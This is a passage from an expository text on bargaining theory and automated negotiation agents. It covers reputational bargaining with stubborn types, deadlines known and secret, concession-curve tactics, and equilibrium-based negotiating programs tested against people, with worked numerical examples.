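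Their result depends on stationarity, meaning that agents do not change their behaviour unless the seller's beliefs about the buyer change. The six-round delay in the previous example violates this condition because the seller learns nothing while both programs demand everything, yet they settle in the next round. Binmore and colleagues report that in the model with fixed delay costs, the two sides agree by the second round if the buyer's strategy is stationary.

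Binmore and colleagues again object that stationarity restricts agents' beliefs as well as their behaviour. Ausubel and colleagues compare the assumption to ruling out any strategy that punishes past betrayal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Assuming stationarity removes many of the effects economists wanted to study.

An example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a seller has no costs and a buyer's valuation is uniformly distributed from $0 to $100. There is no gap, since the gain from trade can be arbitrarily small. Only the seller makes offers, and the interest rate is 10 percent a year. In a stationary equilibrium, the seller's first offer is $4.20 if offers are weekly and $1.63 if they are daily. But Ausubel and Deneckere also constructed equilibria in which the seller starts at $50 and lowers its price very slowly. If the seller ever cuts the price faster than planned,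 the buyer expects the stationary prices from then on, so the seller keeps to the plan. Shorter rounds make this easier to sustain because they lower the stationary prices.

Delay can persist even when each agent can estimate the other's valuation very accurately. *Alternating-offer bargaining with the global games information structure* (Tsoy, 2018) models this case with two agents whose valuations are closely correlated and for whom there is always a gain from trade. Many different prices and delays remain possible even as offers become frequent. Each agent may know the other's valuation almost exactly, and know that the other knows its own almost as well, but this chain of knowledge does not continue forever. Threats therefore remain possible because the agents are still uncertain about each other's beliefs.

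Another explanation is that an agent can choose to be unavailable. In Anat Admati and Motty Perry's model, a responder decides how long to wait before making a counteroffer, and no one can make an offer in the meantime. In the earlier example with valuations of $3 and $1, suppose rounds are very short and the seller is confident enough that it faces the $3 buyer. The seller asks $1.50, which the $3 buyer accepts. The $1 buyer waits until a deal has lost 40 percent of its value and then offers $0.50.

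This wait is just long enough to deter the $3 buyer from copying it. However, as soon as the $1 buyer stops answering, the seller knows its type, and both would be better off agreeing on $0.50 at once. The delay works only because the buyer has committed not to receive any offers.

Ausubel and colleagues report that strikes occur in 10 to 20 percent of contract negotiations and that in the United States they last about 40 days on average. If a union could lower its demand every day, the standard model could predict strikes shorter than this. One possible explanation is that bargaining costs are low at first and rise later, for example when the company runs out of stock. The theory also suggests that longer strikes lead to lower wages. One study of US contracts found that wages fell by 3 percent for every 100 days of strike, but another found no significant relationship.

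### Opponents that may be stubborn

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) replaces uncertainty about valuations or patience with uncertainty about how an opponent bargains. With a small probability, each agent is a stubborn type that always demands the same share and refuses anything less. An ordinary agent can gain by pretending to be stubborn. In software, the stubborn type could be a program whose designer never allows it to lower its demand.

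Suppose the buyer and the seller each demand 60 percent of the $60 surplus, or $36. Each can concede and take $24, or wait for the other to concede. Abreu and Gul show that the talks turn into a war of attrition when both can make offers very often. An agent that offered a compromise would reveal that it was not stubborn and would then have to concede almost immediately.

In equilibrium, each agent concedes at a rate that makes its opponent indifferent between waiting and giving in. If agent i demands a share αᵢ and its opponent j demands αⱼ, agent j can get 1 − αᵢ by conceding now. Waiting costs it rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) per unit of time, where rⱼ is its discount rate. If agent i gives in first, agent j gains αᵢ + αⱼ − 1 more than it would by conceding. The rate at which agent i concedes must therefore be:

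λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1)

If both agents discount at 10 percent a day, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 a day, and half of the talks last longer than about 1.7 days. The longer neither concedes, the more convinced each becomes that the other is stubborn. If each initially assigns a 1 percent probability to the other being stubborn, that probability reaches 100 percent after 23 days. Every ordinary agent has conceded by then, so any two agents still holding out are both stubborn and will never concede.

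Each ordinary agent expects only $24 from these talks, the same as if it conceded at once. The two could have shared $60, so even a 1 percent chance of stubbornness causes enough delay to cost them $12 on average.

A difference in patience changes the outcome sharply. Suppose the buyer discounts at 20 percent a day and the seller still discounts at 10 percent. The seller now has to concede at a rate of 0.4 a day to keep the buyer indifferent, so it builds a reputation for stubbornness twice as fast. In equilibrium, both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. If one agent's reputation reached certainty first, its opponent would give in at that point, and the agent would have no reason to concede just beforehand. The buyer therefore concedes at the start with a probability of 90 percent. If it doesn't, the seller considers it much more likely that the buyer is stubborn, which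 lets the buyer's reputation catch up.

As stubborn types become rarer, the probability that the weaker agent concedes immediately approaches 1 and the delay disappears. The agents' choice of demands then determines the split. In this example, the seller can safely demand two thirds of the surplus. The buyer would build its reputation faster only if it demanded less than a third, but then the two demands would be compatible. In general, when there are many possible stubborn demands, agent 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), the same share as in Rubinstein's game with very short rounds.

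Unlike Rubinstein's result, this one does not depend on the agents strictly alternating offers. After the opening demands, the details of the protocol have almost no effect as long as both agents can make frequent offers. Abreu and Gul acknowledge that their theory, like Rubinstein's, derives the whole split from a seemingly minor feature of the situation. They argue that slight doubts about an opponent's rationality are at least as plausible a starting point as slight impatience, because a long refusal to concede can turn a small doubt into near certainty. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) reports laboratory experiments based on their model in which people did imitate stubborn types.

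Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti added stubborn types to Rubinstein's model of bargaining with private information about patience. One player's discount rate has two possible values, and only that player knows which is correct. The model has many equilibria without stubborn types, but the outcome is essentially unique if each player might be a stubborn type that announces its demand immediately. The players then usually agree almost at once, and the uninformed player gets about what it would get against an opponent known to be patient.

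The delay returns if some stubborn types of the informed player wait before making their first demand. A patient player can then stay silent to distinguish itself from an impatient one, without revealing that it is not stubborn. The equilibrium is still unique, but agreement can take a long time and the uninformed player often does much better. The predicted payoffs also change gradually with the probability that the opponent is patient, whereas in Rubinstein's solution they jump.

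## Bargaining under known and secret deadlines

Many negotiations must end by a certain time. A block of computing time, for example, is worthless once its slot has passed. Rubinstein's game has no last round, but a deadline creates one, and the agents can reason backwards from it. The deadline's effect on the split depends on whether both agents know when it falls and whether the rules determine who makes the last offer.

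### A last round that both agents know

Suppose two agents divide a surplus of 1, take turns proposing, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. If one round remains, the proposer takes everything. If two remain, the responder can refuse and take everything a round later, which is worth 0.9 now, so the first proposer keeps 0.10. With three rounds, a responder that refuses gets 0.10 a round later, worth 0.09 now, so the first proposer keeps 0.91. The same calculation extends to longer games.

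| Rounds | First proposer's share | Who makes the last offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | First proposer |
| 2 | 0.100 | Other agent |
| 3 | 0.910 | First proposer |
| 4 | 0.181 | Other agent |
| 5 | 0.837 | First proposer |
| 10 | 0.343 | Other agent |
| 11 | 0.691 | First proposer |
| 50 | 0.524 | Other agent |
| 51 | 0.529 | First proposer |

The share swings because each extra round changes which agent makes the last offer. With n rounds, the first proposer gets:

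(1 − (−δ)ⁿ) / (1 + δ)

As n grows, δⁿ shrinks towards zero and the share approaches 1/(1 + δ), its value in the game without a deadline, which is 0.526 here. From 38 rounds on, the share stays within one percentage point of that value. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes 390 rounds to come that close to the corresponding no-deadline share.

Exchanging offers faster does not bring the agents to Rubinstein's equal split if the deadline is fixed in clock time. They fit in more rounds, but each round of delay loses less value. If both discount at a continuous rate r and the deadline is a time D away, the share of the agent with the last offer approaches (1 + e^(−rD))/2 as rounds get shorter. At a rate of 10 percent a day, that agent gets 68 percent of the surplus when the deadline is ten days away, 95 percent when it is one day away and 99.8 percent when it is an hour away, even if the agents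 can exchange thousands of offers in that hour.

### Buyers and sellers with different deadlines

*Bilateral bargaining with one-sided uncertain reserve prices* (An, Gatti and Lesser, 2012) applies the same reasoning to a buyer and a seller whose reservation prices, discount factors and deadlines differ. Rounds start at 0, and an agent answers in the round after it receives an offer. A deal after an agent's deadline is worse for that agent than no deal, so the talks effectively end at the earlier of the two deadlines, T. In round T, the responder accepts any price no worse than its reservation price. The agent that proposes in round T − 1 therefore offers exactly the responder's reservation price.

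Earlier offers follow by working backwards. If the buyer values the good at v, the seller's cost is c, and p is the price that the responder would propose in the next round, then:

- The seller asks v − δ_b × (v − p), which leaves the buyer indifferent between accepting and waiting.
- The buyer offers c + δ_s × (p − c), which does the same for the seller.

The block of computing time is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $40, and the discount factors are 0.9 for the buyer and 0.8 for the seller. The buyer proposes in round 0. If the earlier deadline is round 5, the buyer makes the last useful offer, $40, in round 4. In round 3 the seller would ask 100 − 0.9 × 60 = $46, and in round 2 the buyer would offer 40 + 0.8 × 6 = $44.80. By the same reasoning, the seller would ask $50.32 in round 1, so the buyer offers $48.26 in round 0 and the seller accepts.

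| Earlier deadline | Who makes the last useful offer | Agreed price |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Buyer | $40.00 |
| Round 2 | Seller | $88.00 |
| Round 3 | Buyer | $44.80 |
| Round 4 | Seller | $79.36 |
| Round 5 | Buyer | $48.26 |
| Round 6 | Seller | $73.14 |
| Round 7 | Buyer | $50.74 |
| Round 8 | Seller | $68.66 |

The prices converge to $57.14, the price in the game without a deadline. A program can compute them quickly because the computation grows only linearly with the number of rounds.

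The price is the same whichever agent has the earlier deadline. If that deadline falls in round 5, for example, the price is $48.26. *Alternating-offers bargaining in one-to-many and many-to-many settings* (An, Gatti and Lesser, 2016) attributes the stronger position to the agent that acts just before the deadline. A shorter deadline can even be an advantage. If both agents can continue until round 6, a buyer that publicly commits to stopping in round 5 saves almost $25.

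### Why secret deadlines lead to waiting

That advantage comes from a fixed order of moves, which many negotiations do not have. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, study agents that can make and accept offers at any moment and in any order. Each agent has a firm deadline that only it knows, but both know how likely each possible deadline is and how large the surplus is. Sandholm and Vulkan show that in the only sequential equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the first deadline, when the agent that has run out of time concedes the whole surplus.

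An example shows why the agents cannot settle earlier. Suppose the surplus is $60, each agent's deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten days, and neither agent discounts. If both wait, an agent with d days left wins the surplus when its opponent's deadline comes first, which has probability d/10. An agent with eight days left expects $48, and one with two days left expects $12.

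Suppose a mediator suggests $30 each at the start, and the deal goes through only if both agents accept. An agent with more than five days expects more than $30 from waiting, so it refuses. An agent with four days should also refuse, even though it expects only $24 from waiting. The deal would go through only if its opponent also had less than five days, and the agent would outlast such an opponent four times out of five, so waiting would then be worth $48.

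The same reasoning applies to everyone with more than 2.5 days, then to everyone with more than 1.25 days, and so on, until no agent with any time left accepts. An uneven split fails too. If the mediator offers one agent $45, that agent accepts only if it has less than three quarters of the longest time an accepting opponent could have. The opponent, offered $15, accepts only if it has less than a quarter of the longest time the first agent could have. Both conditions can hold only if those limits shrink to zero.

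Sandholm and Vulkan explain that the result arises because an agent that offers a split signals that its deadline is early, so the other agent should refuse and wait. If the other agent accepts, the first agent learns that it offered too much, because it could have outlasted its opponent.

At its deadline, an agent gets nothing whether it concedes or lets the talks fail. Offering an equal split at the last moment would not help, because the opponent would infer that the agent's deadline was near and wait.

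Attitudes to risk do not change this outcome. An agent with square-root utility would take a certain $30 over a 70 percent chance of $60, so the limit in the example falls by 29 percent at each step instead of by half, but it still falls to zero.

Discounting makes an early deal more attractive, but usually not enough for agents to agree to one. At a discount rate of 10 percent a day, the limit in the example falls from 10 days to 6.9, then 4.3, then 2.4. Sandholm and Vulkan find that in most cases an agent's payoff does not depend on its discount factor.

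### Which assumptions matter

The qualification "in most cases" is needed because there are exceptions when delay quickly reduces the surplus. At a rate of 20 percent a day in the same example, even an agent with the full ten days values waiting at only $25.94, so agents with every possible deadline would accept the mediator's $30 and the unravelling would never start. Unravelling requires deadlines close enough that most of the surplus remains when the first one arrives.

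The freedom to make offers at any moment matters even more. If the agent with the earlier deadline could make a final offer that left its opponent time to accept but not to make a counteroffer, it would demand and get the whole surplus instead of nothing, as in the game with a known last round. Designers of a marketplace that runs in discrete rounds therefore cannot rely on Sandholm and Vulkan's result, even if all deadlines are secret.

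The result also assumes that an agent will accept a deal that is worth nothing to it rather than end with no deal. Many users would tell their program to insist on at least a small profit. If both agents know this, the one with more time has to leave the other that profit, but if it waits until the last moment to find out how much the other requires, there may be no time left to close the deal.

Finally, the agents must be sure of each other's rationality. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* adds a deadline of uncertain timing to Abreu and Gul's model of bargaining with stubborn types. Rational agents again imitate the stubborn types, and now hold out in the hope that the other will concede before time runs out. When stubborn agents have fixed demands and are very rare, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, however impatient each agent is. The agents still make many last-minute deals,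 but neither takes the whole surplus merely because it has more time.

### Choosing a concession curve

Sandholm and Vulkan's agents make only extreme demands. In *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings instead assume that both agents follow time-dependent tactics, in which a curve sets how far an agent has moved from its opening price toward its reservation price at each moment. An agent can choose a Boulware curve and barely move until its time is almost up, or a conceder curve and move most of the way early on. The task is to find the best curve for an agent given its beliefs.

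The agent considers two possible deadlines and two possible reservation prices for its opponent, and assigns a probability to each. Unlike in Sandholm and Vulkan's model, the opponent does not know these probabilities. It also does not know the agent's discount factor or which curve the agent uses.

Fatima and colleagues distinguish six situations for a buyer. The seller's two possible deadlines may both fall before the buyer's, both after it, or one before and one after. In each case, the buyer may gain or lose from a later agreement. An agent can gain from a later agreement if, for example, it has to provide a service as soon as the talks end and would prefer to do so later.

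Suppose the buyer prefers a late deal and has plenty of time, while the seller has to stop on day 5 or day 10. Because the seller follows a time-dependent tactic, it will lower its price to its reservation price by its deadline, so the buyer never has to offer more than that. The buyer can guarantee a deal by holding out for most of the time until day 5 and offering the reservation price by then. Delaying that offer until day 10 gives the buyer the latest possible deal, but no deal if the seller stops on day 5.

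If the buyer's payoff rises in proportion to the day of agreement, the choice comes down to a short calculation. Let α be the probability of the day-5 deadline. The cautious curve leads to a deal on day 5 with probability α, and otherwise to a deal somewhere between day 5 and day 10, or day 7.5 on average. The slower curve leads to a deal on day 10 with probability 1 − α. The two are equally good when:

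5α + 7.5(1 − α) = 10(1 − α)

This gives α = 1/3, so the buyer should delay only if the early deadline is less likely than that. In an experiment with different deadlines, Fatima and colleagues found a threshold of about 0.3, which rose as the gap between the two deadlines grew.

If the seller might outlast the buyer, the buyer must be willing to raise its offer to its reservation price by its own deadline. Fatima and colleagues agree with Sandholm and Vulkan that the agent with the longer deadline gets the whole price surplus. But discounting still affects payoffs in Fatima and colleagues' model, because the agents begin with different offers and can agree before the first deadline.

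These results identify the best of the curves that Fatima and colleagues compare, against an opponent that also follows one. They do not show that following such a curve is a best reply. A seller that knew the buyer would wait for it to drop to its reservation price would have good reason not to drop that far. The method's advantage is that a program can use it without solving for an equilibrium. *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time Sensitive Domains* extends the idea by dropping the fixed family of curves. Given estimates of how likely the opponent is to accept each offer, its method calculates how many concessions to make, how large each should be and in what order to make them.

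### Equilibrium when one deadline is uncertain

Gatti, Di Giunta and Marino (2008), in *Alternating-Offers Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertain Deadlines*, look for an equilibrium when the agents take turns making offers and the seller does not know the buyer's deadline. Everything about the seller is common knowledge. As with private valuations, the equilibrium has to specify the seller's beliefs as well as both agents' strategies.

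Di Giunta and Gatti (2006) showed in *Alternating-Offers Bargaining Under One-Sided Uncertainty on Deadlines* that sometimes no equilibrium exists in pure strategies, in which agents never choose at random, whatever the seller would believe after an unexpected move.

A short version of the computing example shows how. Both agents have a discount factor of 0.9, and the talks can go as follows:

1. The buyer makes an offer.
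2. The seller accepts or names its own price.
3. The buyer accepts or makes a last offer. Half of all buyers have to finish at this step.
4. If the buyer has a late deadline, the seller accepts or refuses the last offer.

A buyer with a late deadline can get the block for $40 at step 4, so at step 3 it accepts nothing above $46. A buyer with an early deadline has no later chance and accepts up to $100. A seller that assigns equal probability to the two deadlines asks for $100 at step 2, because its average gain is then $30, compared with $6 from asking for $46. It would therefore refuse any opening offer below $67 at step 2.

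Consider what the two buyers could offer at step 1:

- If both make the same offer and the seller accepts it, the price has to be at least $67. But a late buyer would rather wait than pay more than $51.40.
- If both make the same offer and the seller refuses it, the seller asks for $100 and an early buyer gains nothing. It would do better to offer just over $94, which the seller accepts whatever it believes.
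- If they make different offers, the late buyer's offer shows that it has time, and the seller settles for $46 or so. An early buyer would copy that offer, because revealing its own deadline would cost it $94.

The agents therefore have to randomise. In one equilibrium, a late buyer offers $46, while an early buyer offers $94 seven times out of eight and $46 otherwise. The seller always accepts $94 but accepts $46 only one time in nine. These probabilities make the early buyer indifferent between its two offers and the seller indifferent between accepting and rejecting $46.

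Gatti and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if agents can randomise their actions. They give one rule for choosing a definite action and another for assigning probabilities to actions, and show that the two never apply at the same time. Their algorithm works backwards from the latest possible deadline, using whichever rule applies at each point. When utilities are linear, its running time grows in proportion to m × T, where m is the number of issues and T is the length of the talks. The number of possible deadlines does not affect this growth rate.

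Private reservation prices are much harder to handle. The 2012 algorithm by An and colleagues finds every pure-strategy equilibrium when the seller is unsure what the buyer would pay, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the talks. In tests with up to nine types of buyer and deadlines of up to 14 rounds, it took less than 30 seconds on average. At least one pure-strategy equilibrium existed in about 99.7 percent of cases. *Solving Strategic Bargaining with Arbitrary One–Sided Uncertainty*, by Ceppi, Gatti and Iuliano, presents a more general method, but according to An and colleagues it can handle only games with fewer than five types and ten rounds.

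### A faster method that can fail

Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings also moved from choosing curves to computing equilibria, in a study of talks over several issues where each agent is uncertain about the other's deadline. They concluded that settling all the issues together as a package deal was better than settling them separately, either at the same time or one after another. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* argues that such models need both deadlines and discount factors, because talks cannot go on indefinitely and many goods lose value as talks continue.

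An and colleagues credit Fatima's group with a fast algorithm for bargaining with private information, but show that the strategies it produces may not form a sequential equilibrium. The algorithm works backwards using the seller's initial beliefs at every step, and only afterwards fits the later beliefs to the strategies.

In their counterexample, the good costs the seller $10 and is worth $90 to 80 percent of buyers and $70 to the rest. The discount factors are 0.7 for the seller and 0.8 for the buyer. The seller proposes first, and the talks end in round 5. The algorithm has the seller ask for $52.79, which only a buyer who values the good at $90 is supposed to accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the buyer values it at $70.

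But a seller that believes this accepts a counteroffer of $41.92. A $90 buyer that refuses the opening price and makes that counteroffer gains $48.08 a round later, which is worth $38.46 now. Accepting the opening price would gain it $37.21. The calculation missed this because it did not account for how the buyer could exploit the belief that its own refusal created. An and colleagues report that Gatti's group had already found the same fault in the algorithm's treatment of uncertain deadlines.

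A designer might still prefer a fast approximation if the opponent cannot find its flaw, but if the opponent knows the program's rule, the approximation saves computing time and leads to a predictable loss.

### Several sellers

A buyer that can talk to several sellers at once depends less on any one deadline. An, Gatti and Lesser, in *Extending Alternating-Offers Bargaining in One-to-Many and Many-to-Many Settings*, extend alternating offers to this case. The buyer makes offers to every seller in one round, and the sellers make theirs in the next. An acceptance becomes binding only when the agent that made the offer confirms it. Without this step, a buyer would have to buy from every seller that accepted its offer.

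With complete information, the seller with the lowest cost makes the sale, at a price between its own cost and the second-lowest cost. Suppose one seller can supply the computing block for $40 and a second for $50, and the discount factors are again 0.9 for the buyer and 0.8 for the cheaper seller. If the buyer proposes first, it pays at most $48, because the cheaper seller could get at most $50 by waiting a round, and that $10 profit is worth only 0.8 × $10 = $8 to it now. If the sellers propose first, the price is at most $50.

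Competition therefore removes most of the price swing that a known deadline causes. The price can still fall below $48 when the buyer makes the last offer, but it cannot rise to $73 when the cheaper seller does. This holds if the second seller has time to complete a deal and its cost is no more than about $61 in this example. The price then does not depend on the second seller's discount factor or exact deadline, or on anything about sellers with higher costs.

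Computation grows in proportion to the number of sellers times the number of rounds. If only the buyer's deadline or only the cheapest seller's deadline is uncertain, the algorithm of Gatti and colleagues still works after a small change that caps the offers. An and colleagues leave open the case in which both are uncertain. They found in 2016 that when several buyers also compete, an agent's power rises with the number of possible partners and falls with the number of competitors.

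### Whether to reveal a deadline

In Sandholm and Vulkan's equilibrium, the agent with the earlier deadline loses the entire surplus whether or not its opponent knows that deadline. Secrecy only causes delay, because both agents wait to find out whose deadline is earlier. If they could prove their deadlines at the start, the agent with the later deadline would still get the surplus, but without the delay.

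Unsupported claims would not achieve this, since every agent would claim to have plenty of time. Sandholm and Vulkan present a protocol that produces the equilibrium outcome and makes following it each agent's best strategy whatever the other does. One design with this property would ask both agents for their deadlines, wait until the earlier reported date, and then award everything to the agent that reported the later one. An agent that exaggerates its deadline changes the result only when its opponent's deadline falls between its true date and its reported one, and it then wins too late to benefit from the deal. The delay removes the incentive to exaggerate that agents would have if the protocol made the award immediately.

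With alternating offers, some agents gain by disclosing their deadlines. In the four-step example, a buyer that proved it had until step 4 would pay $45.40 at once and gain $54.60. Without proof, its average gain is $49.20, because the seller usually refuses its opening offer. A buyer that has to finish at step 3 expects to gain $6 whether or not proof is possible. If buyers could prove their deadlines, every buyer that had until step 4 would do so, and the seller would treat any buyer that offered no proof as having to finish at step 3.

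An agent that knows the deadline may also suffer from its opponent's ignorance. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), players lose track of time in talks with a fixed end. In one equilibrium, the proposer keeps making the offer it prefers until the final period, when it considers making the one the respondent prefers. That concession reveals that the deadline has arrived. The respondent sometimes refuses earlier offers, hoping for this concession. Its confusion about the time gives it its bargaining power, which it would lose if the proposer could prove that the last round had come.

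Uncertainty about a deadline does not always cause delay. Calabuig and colleagues (2004) study agents that commit themselves during the talks and can later back down for a penalty. If the deadline arrives unexpectedly, the agents have one last chance to agree. They find that delays occur only when the penalty for backing down is large enough.

Hurkens and Vulkan (2006), in *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining*, model a market in which traders meet in random pairs, know each other's deadlines, and can be matched again if they fail to agree and still have time. Traders with longer deadlines do better, but a mixture of long and short deadlines can cause delay even though the deadlines are known. A central system that controls who meets whom, without interfering in the bargaining, eliminates the delay. Traders with long deadlines do worse under this system than under random matching, yet Hurkens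 and Vulkan find that no delay occurs when all traders can choose between the two. Hurkens and Vulkan (2015) extend the analysis to traders who do not know their partner's deadline, and show that a stable pattern of trade still exists.

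## How working negotiation programs use the two models

Most negotiation programs take turns making offers, as Rubinstein's agents do, but few calculate an equilibrium of the game they are playing. Turn-taking is easy to reuse because a program only needs rules for when to reply and whether to accept. An equilibrium strategy also depends on the other side's payoffs, which are often unknown. Designers have borrowed less from Zeuthen. Some programs keep his ban on taking back an offer, but they rarely compare the two sides' willingness to risk conflict.

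### Agents built on an equilibrium

In *A Strategic Negotiations Model with Applications to an International Crisis*, Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1993) adapted alternating offers to crises in which either side can leave the talks and one side may gain from delay. They later developed the approach with Gilad Zlotkin. Their example is an imaginary hijacking in which an airliner bound for Israel has to land in Cairo. Israel and the hijackers bargain over how many prisoners Israel will release, while Egypt mediates. Time generally favours the hijackers, but Israel can end the talks with a military operation.

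This example shows why an agent that gains from delay might still settle at once. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 points, and each round of delay gives A an extra point and takes two from B. An agent can leave the talks when it responds to an offer. If either leaves, B gets 3 points and A gets none, adjusted for any delay so far.

A gains one point for each round of delay, so it would benefit from prolonging the talks forever if B could not leave. Because B can leave, A asks for 7 points when it proposes first, and B accepts the remaining 3. If B proposes first, it has to offer A 8 points, since A could refuse and get 7 a round later plus one for the delay. B settles for the remaining 2 because waiting a round would leave it with only 1.

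*Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations* (Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues, 2008) describes an agent built on this kind of analysis and tested against people. The scenario was a 1995 dispute between Canada and Spain over fishing in the North Atlantic. The two sides had to agree on a total catch between 1 and 54 tons. They could also discuss trade sanctions, cuts in pollution from Spanish ships, and Canadian subsidies for removing some of those ships. Either side could end the talks by using force, and both knew all the payoffs. Canada lost 5 points and Spain gained 10 for each period of delay.

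The agent works backwards from the deadline. Just before the deadline, each side would propose its favourite among the deals that both sides prefer to the status quo and to the use of force. The model has no fixed order of turns, and if both sides send a message at once, each is equally likely to count. A deal one period earlier therefore has to give each side at least the average of what it would get from those two proposals. The agent repeats the calculation to find a target deal for each period.

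In preliminary experiments, this strategy frustrated the people negotiating against it, and the talks often ended without a deal. Kraus and colleagues therefore added heuristics. The agent could open by demanding more than its target and later accept slightly less than the target. It also assumed that people would keep their promises, although the rules enforced only the agreed catch. Under strict equilibrium reasoning, a Spanish promise to cut pollution would have been worthless, because Spain would lose points by keeping it.

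The table gives the average points in the talks that ended in agreement, from 45 simulations with computer science students at Bar-Ilan University.

| Players | Canada | Spain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 612 | 723 | 1,336 |
| Student as Canada, agent as Spain | 599 | 845 | 1,445 |
| Agent as Canada, student as Spain | 607 | 827 | 1,434 |

The agent scored significantly higher than students did when playing Spain, and about the same when playing Canada. But students playing Spain scored about 100 points more against the agent than against another student. The agent seems to have been better at finding deals with a high combined score than at winning a larger share for itself. For example, removing 20 ships gave Canada 45 points and Spain 100. Every deal with the agent removed all 20, while pairs of students agreed to remove only 13.5 on average.

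In 48 more simulations at the University of Maryland, the agent again played Spain and averaged 848 points when the talks ended in agreement. The simulations confirm the result with different people, but in the same dispute and with full information.

Lin and Kraus, in *Automated Negotiations*, conclude that an equilibrium agent needs heuristics when it negotiates with people, because people often depart from equilibrium play. They also describe Diplomat, an earlier agent that Kraus and Daniel Lehmann built for the board game Diplomacy. Diplomat used heuristics to estimate its rivals' attitudes to risk and whether they would keep their promises. Most human players could not tell which player was the program, but it played too few games for a statistical test.

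### Agents that must compute what a deal is worth

The fishing agent could look up the value of any deal in a table. In *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, Larson and Sandholm study agents that need computing time to work out what a deal is worth. In their example, two delivery companies can plan their routes separately or save mileage by pooling their deliveries. Finding the best routes would take too long, so each company's program uses an algorithm whose solution improves the longer it runs.

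In every round, each program uses one step of computation to work on its own company's routes, the other company's routes or the joint plan. One program then offers the other a payment to cooperate. Neither can see what the other has computed, but an offer reveals some of it.

Suppose both programs can predict how good each plan will be by the deadline. The proposer, which will make the last offer, could find a plan for its own routes worth $300 or a joint plan worth $1,000. The responder could find a plan for its own routes worth $400. In equilibrium, neither makes a serious offer before the deadline. The responder spends all its time on its own routes, so that it has $400 to fall back on. The proposer spends all its time on the joint plan, offers the responder $400 at the deadline and keeps $600. If the joint plan were worth only $650, the proposer would work on its own routes instead,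 because cooperating would leave it $250 rather than $300.

The talks can fail if progress is unpredictable. Suppose the joint plan is worth $1,000, the responder's separate plan is equally likely to be worth $300 or $700, and the proposer has no separate plan. Offering $700 would earn the proposer $300 for certain. Offering $300 would earn the proposer $700 half the time, or $350 on average, so the proposer makes the lower offer. Half the time the responder refuses, although cooperating would have been worth $300 more in total than the separate plan.

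The agents wait to make offers because, as in Sandholm and Vulkan's model of secret deadlines, an early offer reveals too much. The main exception is when all the algorithms stop improving before the deadline, and the agents may then settle early. The agent with more time does not always have the advantage, because it also matters which agent makes the offer at the earlier deadline.

Turn-taking therefore does not change the outcome in most of these cases. Larson and Sandholm see a practical benefit in this, because a designer can calculate a strategy in advance for the much simpler game with a single offer. During the talks, a program with limited computing time might be unable to keep updating its beliefs about what the other program has computed.

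### Concession curves

Other designers abandoned equilibrium and asked only how far an agent should have conceded by a given time. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, developed their approach for British Telecom's process for preparing quotes for customers' networks. Agents representing departments such as sales, design and legal advice negotiate over the price, quality and timing of the services they provide to one another. Agents representing outside firms compete to check customers' credit.

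These agents do not know one another's payoffs or methods of reasoning, or even whether an acceptable deal exists. Faratin and colleagues therefore use tactics, which are formulas that calculate the next offer. With a time-dependent tactic, a buyer's offer at time t is:

offer = lowest price + α(t) × (highest price − lowest price)

α(t) = k + (1 − k) × (t / T)^(1/β)

Here T is the buyer's deadline, k determines its opening offer, and β determines the shape of its concession curve. With β = 1, the buyer concedes at a steady rate. With a lower value, it makes most of its concessions near the deadline, which is called a Boulware curve. With a higher value, it makes most of them early.

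Suppose a buyer of computing time opens at $50 and will pay up to $100 by round 10, so k is zero. The seller, whose cost is $40, starts at $100 and lowers its price by $6 a round. The table uses β = 0.25 for a stubborn buyer and β = 4 for a conciliatory one.

| Round | Stubborn buyer offers | Conciliatory buyer offers | Seller asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $100 |
| 2 | $50.08 | $83.44 | $88 |
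| 4 | $51.28 | $89.76 | $76 |
| 6 | $56.48 | $94.01 | $64 |
| 8 | $70.48 | $97.29 | $52 |
| 10 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $40 |

An agent accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the one it is about to make. If the seller makes its offer first in each round, it accepts the conciliatory buyer's $83.44 after round 2, because it was about to ask for $82. The stubborn buyer accepts a price of $58 in round 7, when it was about to offer $62.

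Stubbornness saves the buyer about $25 here, but it can lose a deal. If the seller had a cost of $60 and had to finish by round 5, it would not sell to the stubborn buyer, whose offers would have reached only $53.13 by then. The conciliatory buyer would have offered enough to cover that cost in the first round.

Unlike an agent that follows Zeuthen's rule, a time-dependent agent concedes on schedule even if its opponent has far more to lose from a conflict. Faratin and colleagues leave the choice of β to the designer, and later work has looked for optimal schedules for agents that are unsure of their opponent's deadline.

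In resource-dependent tactics, the pressure on the agent comes from something other than time. If the resource is the number of sellers negotiating with the buyer, one version of the formula is α = k + (1 − k) × e^(−number of sellers). The same buyer would offer $68.39 with one seller and $52.49 with three.

Agents using behaviour-dependent tactics imitate the opponent. Suppose the buyer has offered $50 and the seller then lowers its price from $100 to $90. A buyer that imitates the proportional change multiplies its offer by 100/90 and offers $55.56. A buyer that imitates the dollar change offers $60, perhaps with a small random adjustment. A third version averages the opponent's changes over several rounds, so a single large concession affects its offer less.

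An agent that imitates its opponent's concessions won't concede to an opponent that never does, but it needs another way to choose its first offers because it has nothing yet to imitate. Two imitators can also get stuck, because once both repeat their offers, neither has a concession to copy. A random adjustment to their offers can help by giving them a change to respond to.

Agents can combine tactics by taking a weighted average of the offers each tactic produces. If a time-based tactic produces an offer of $52, an imitation tactic produces $60, and the time-based tactic has three times the weight, the buyer offers $54. As its deadline approaches, the buyer can give the time-based tactic even more weight.

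### Estimating the opponent's preferences

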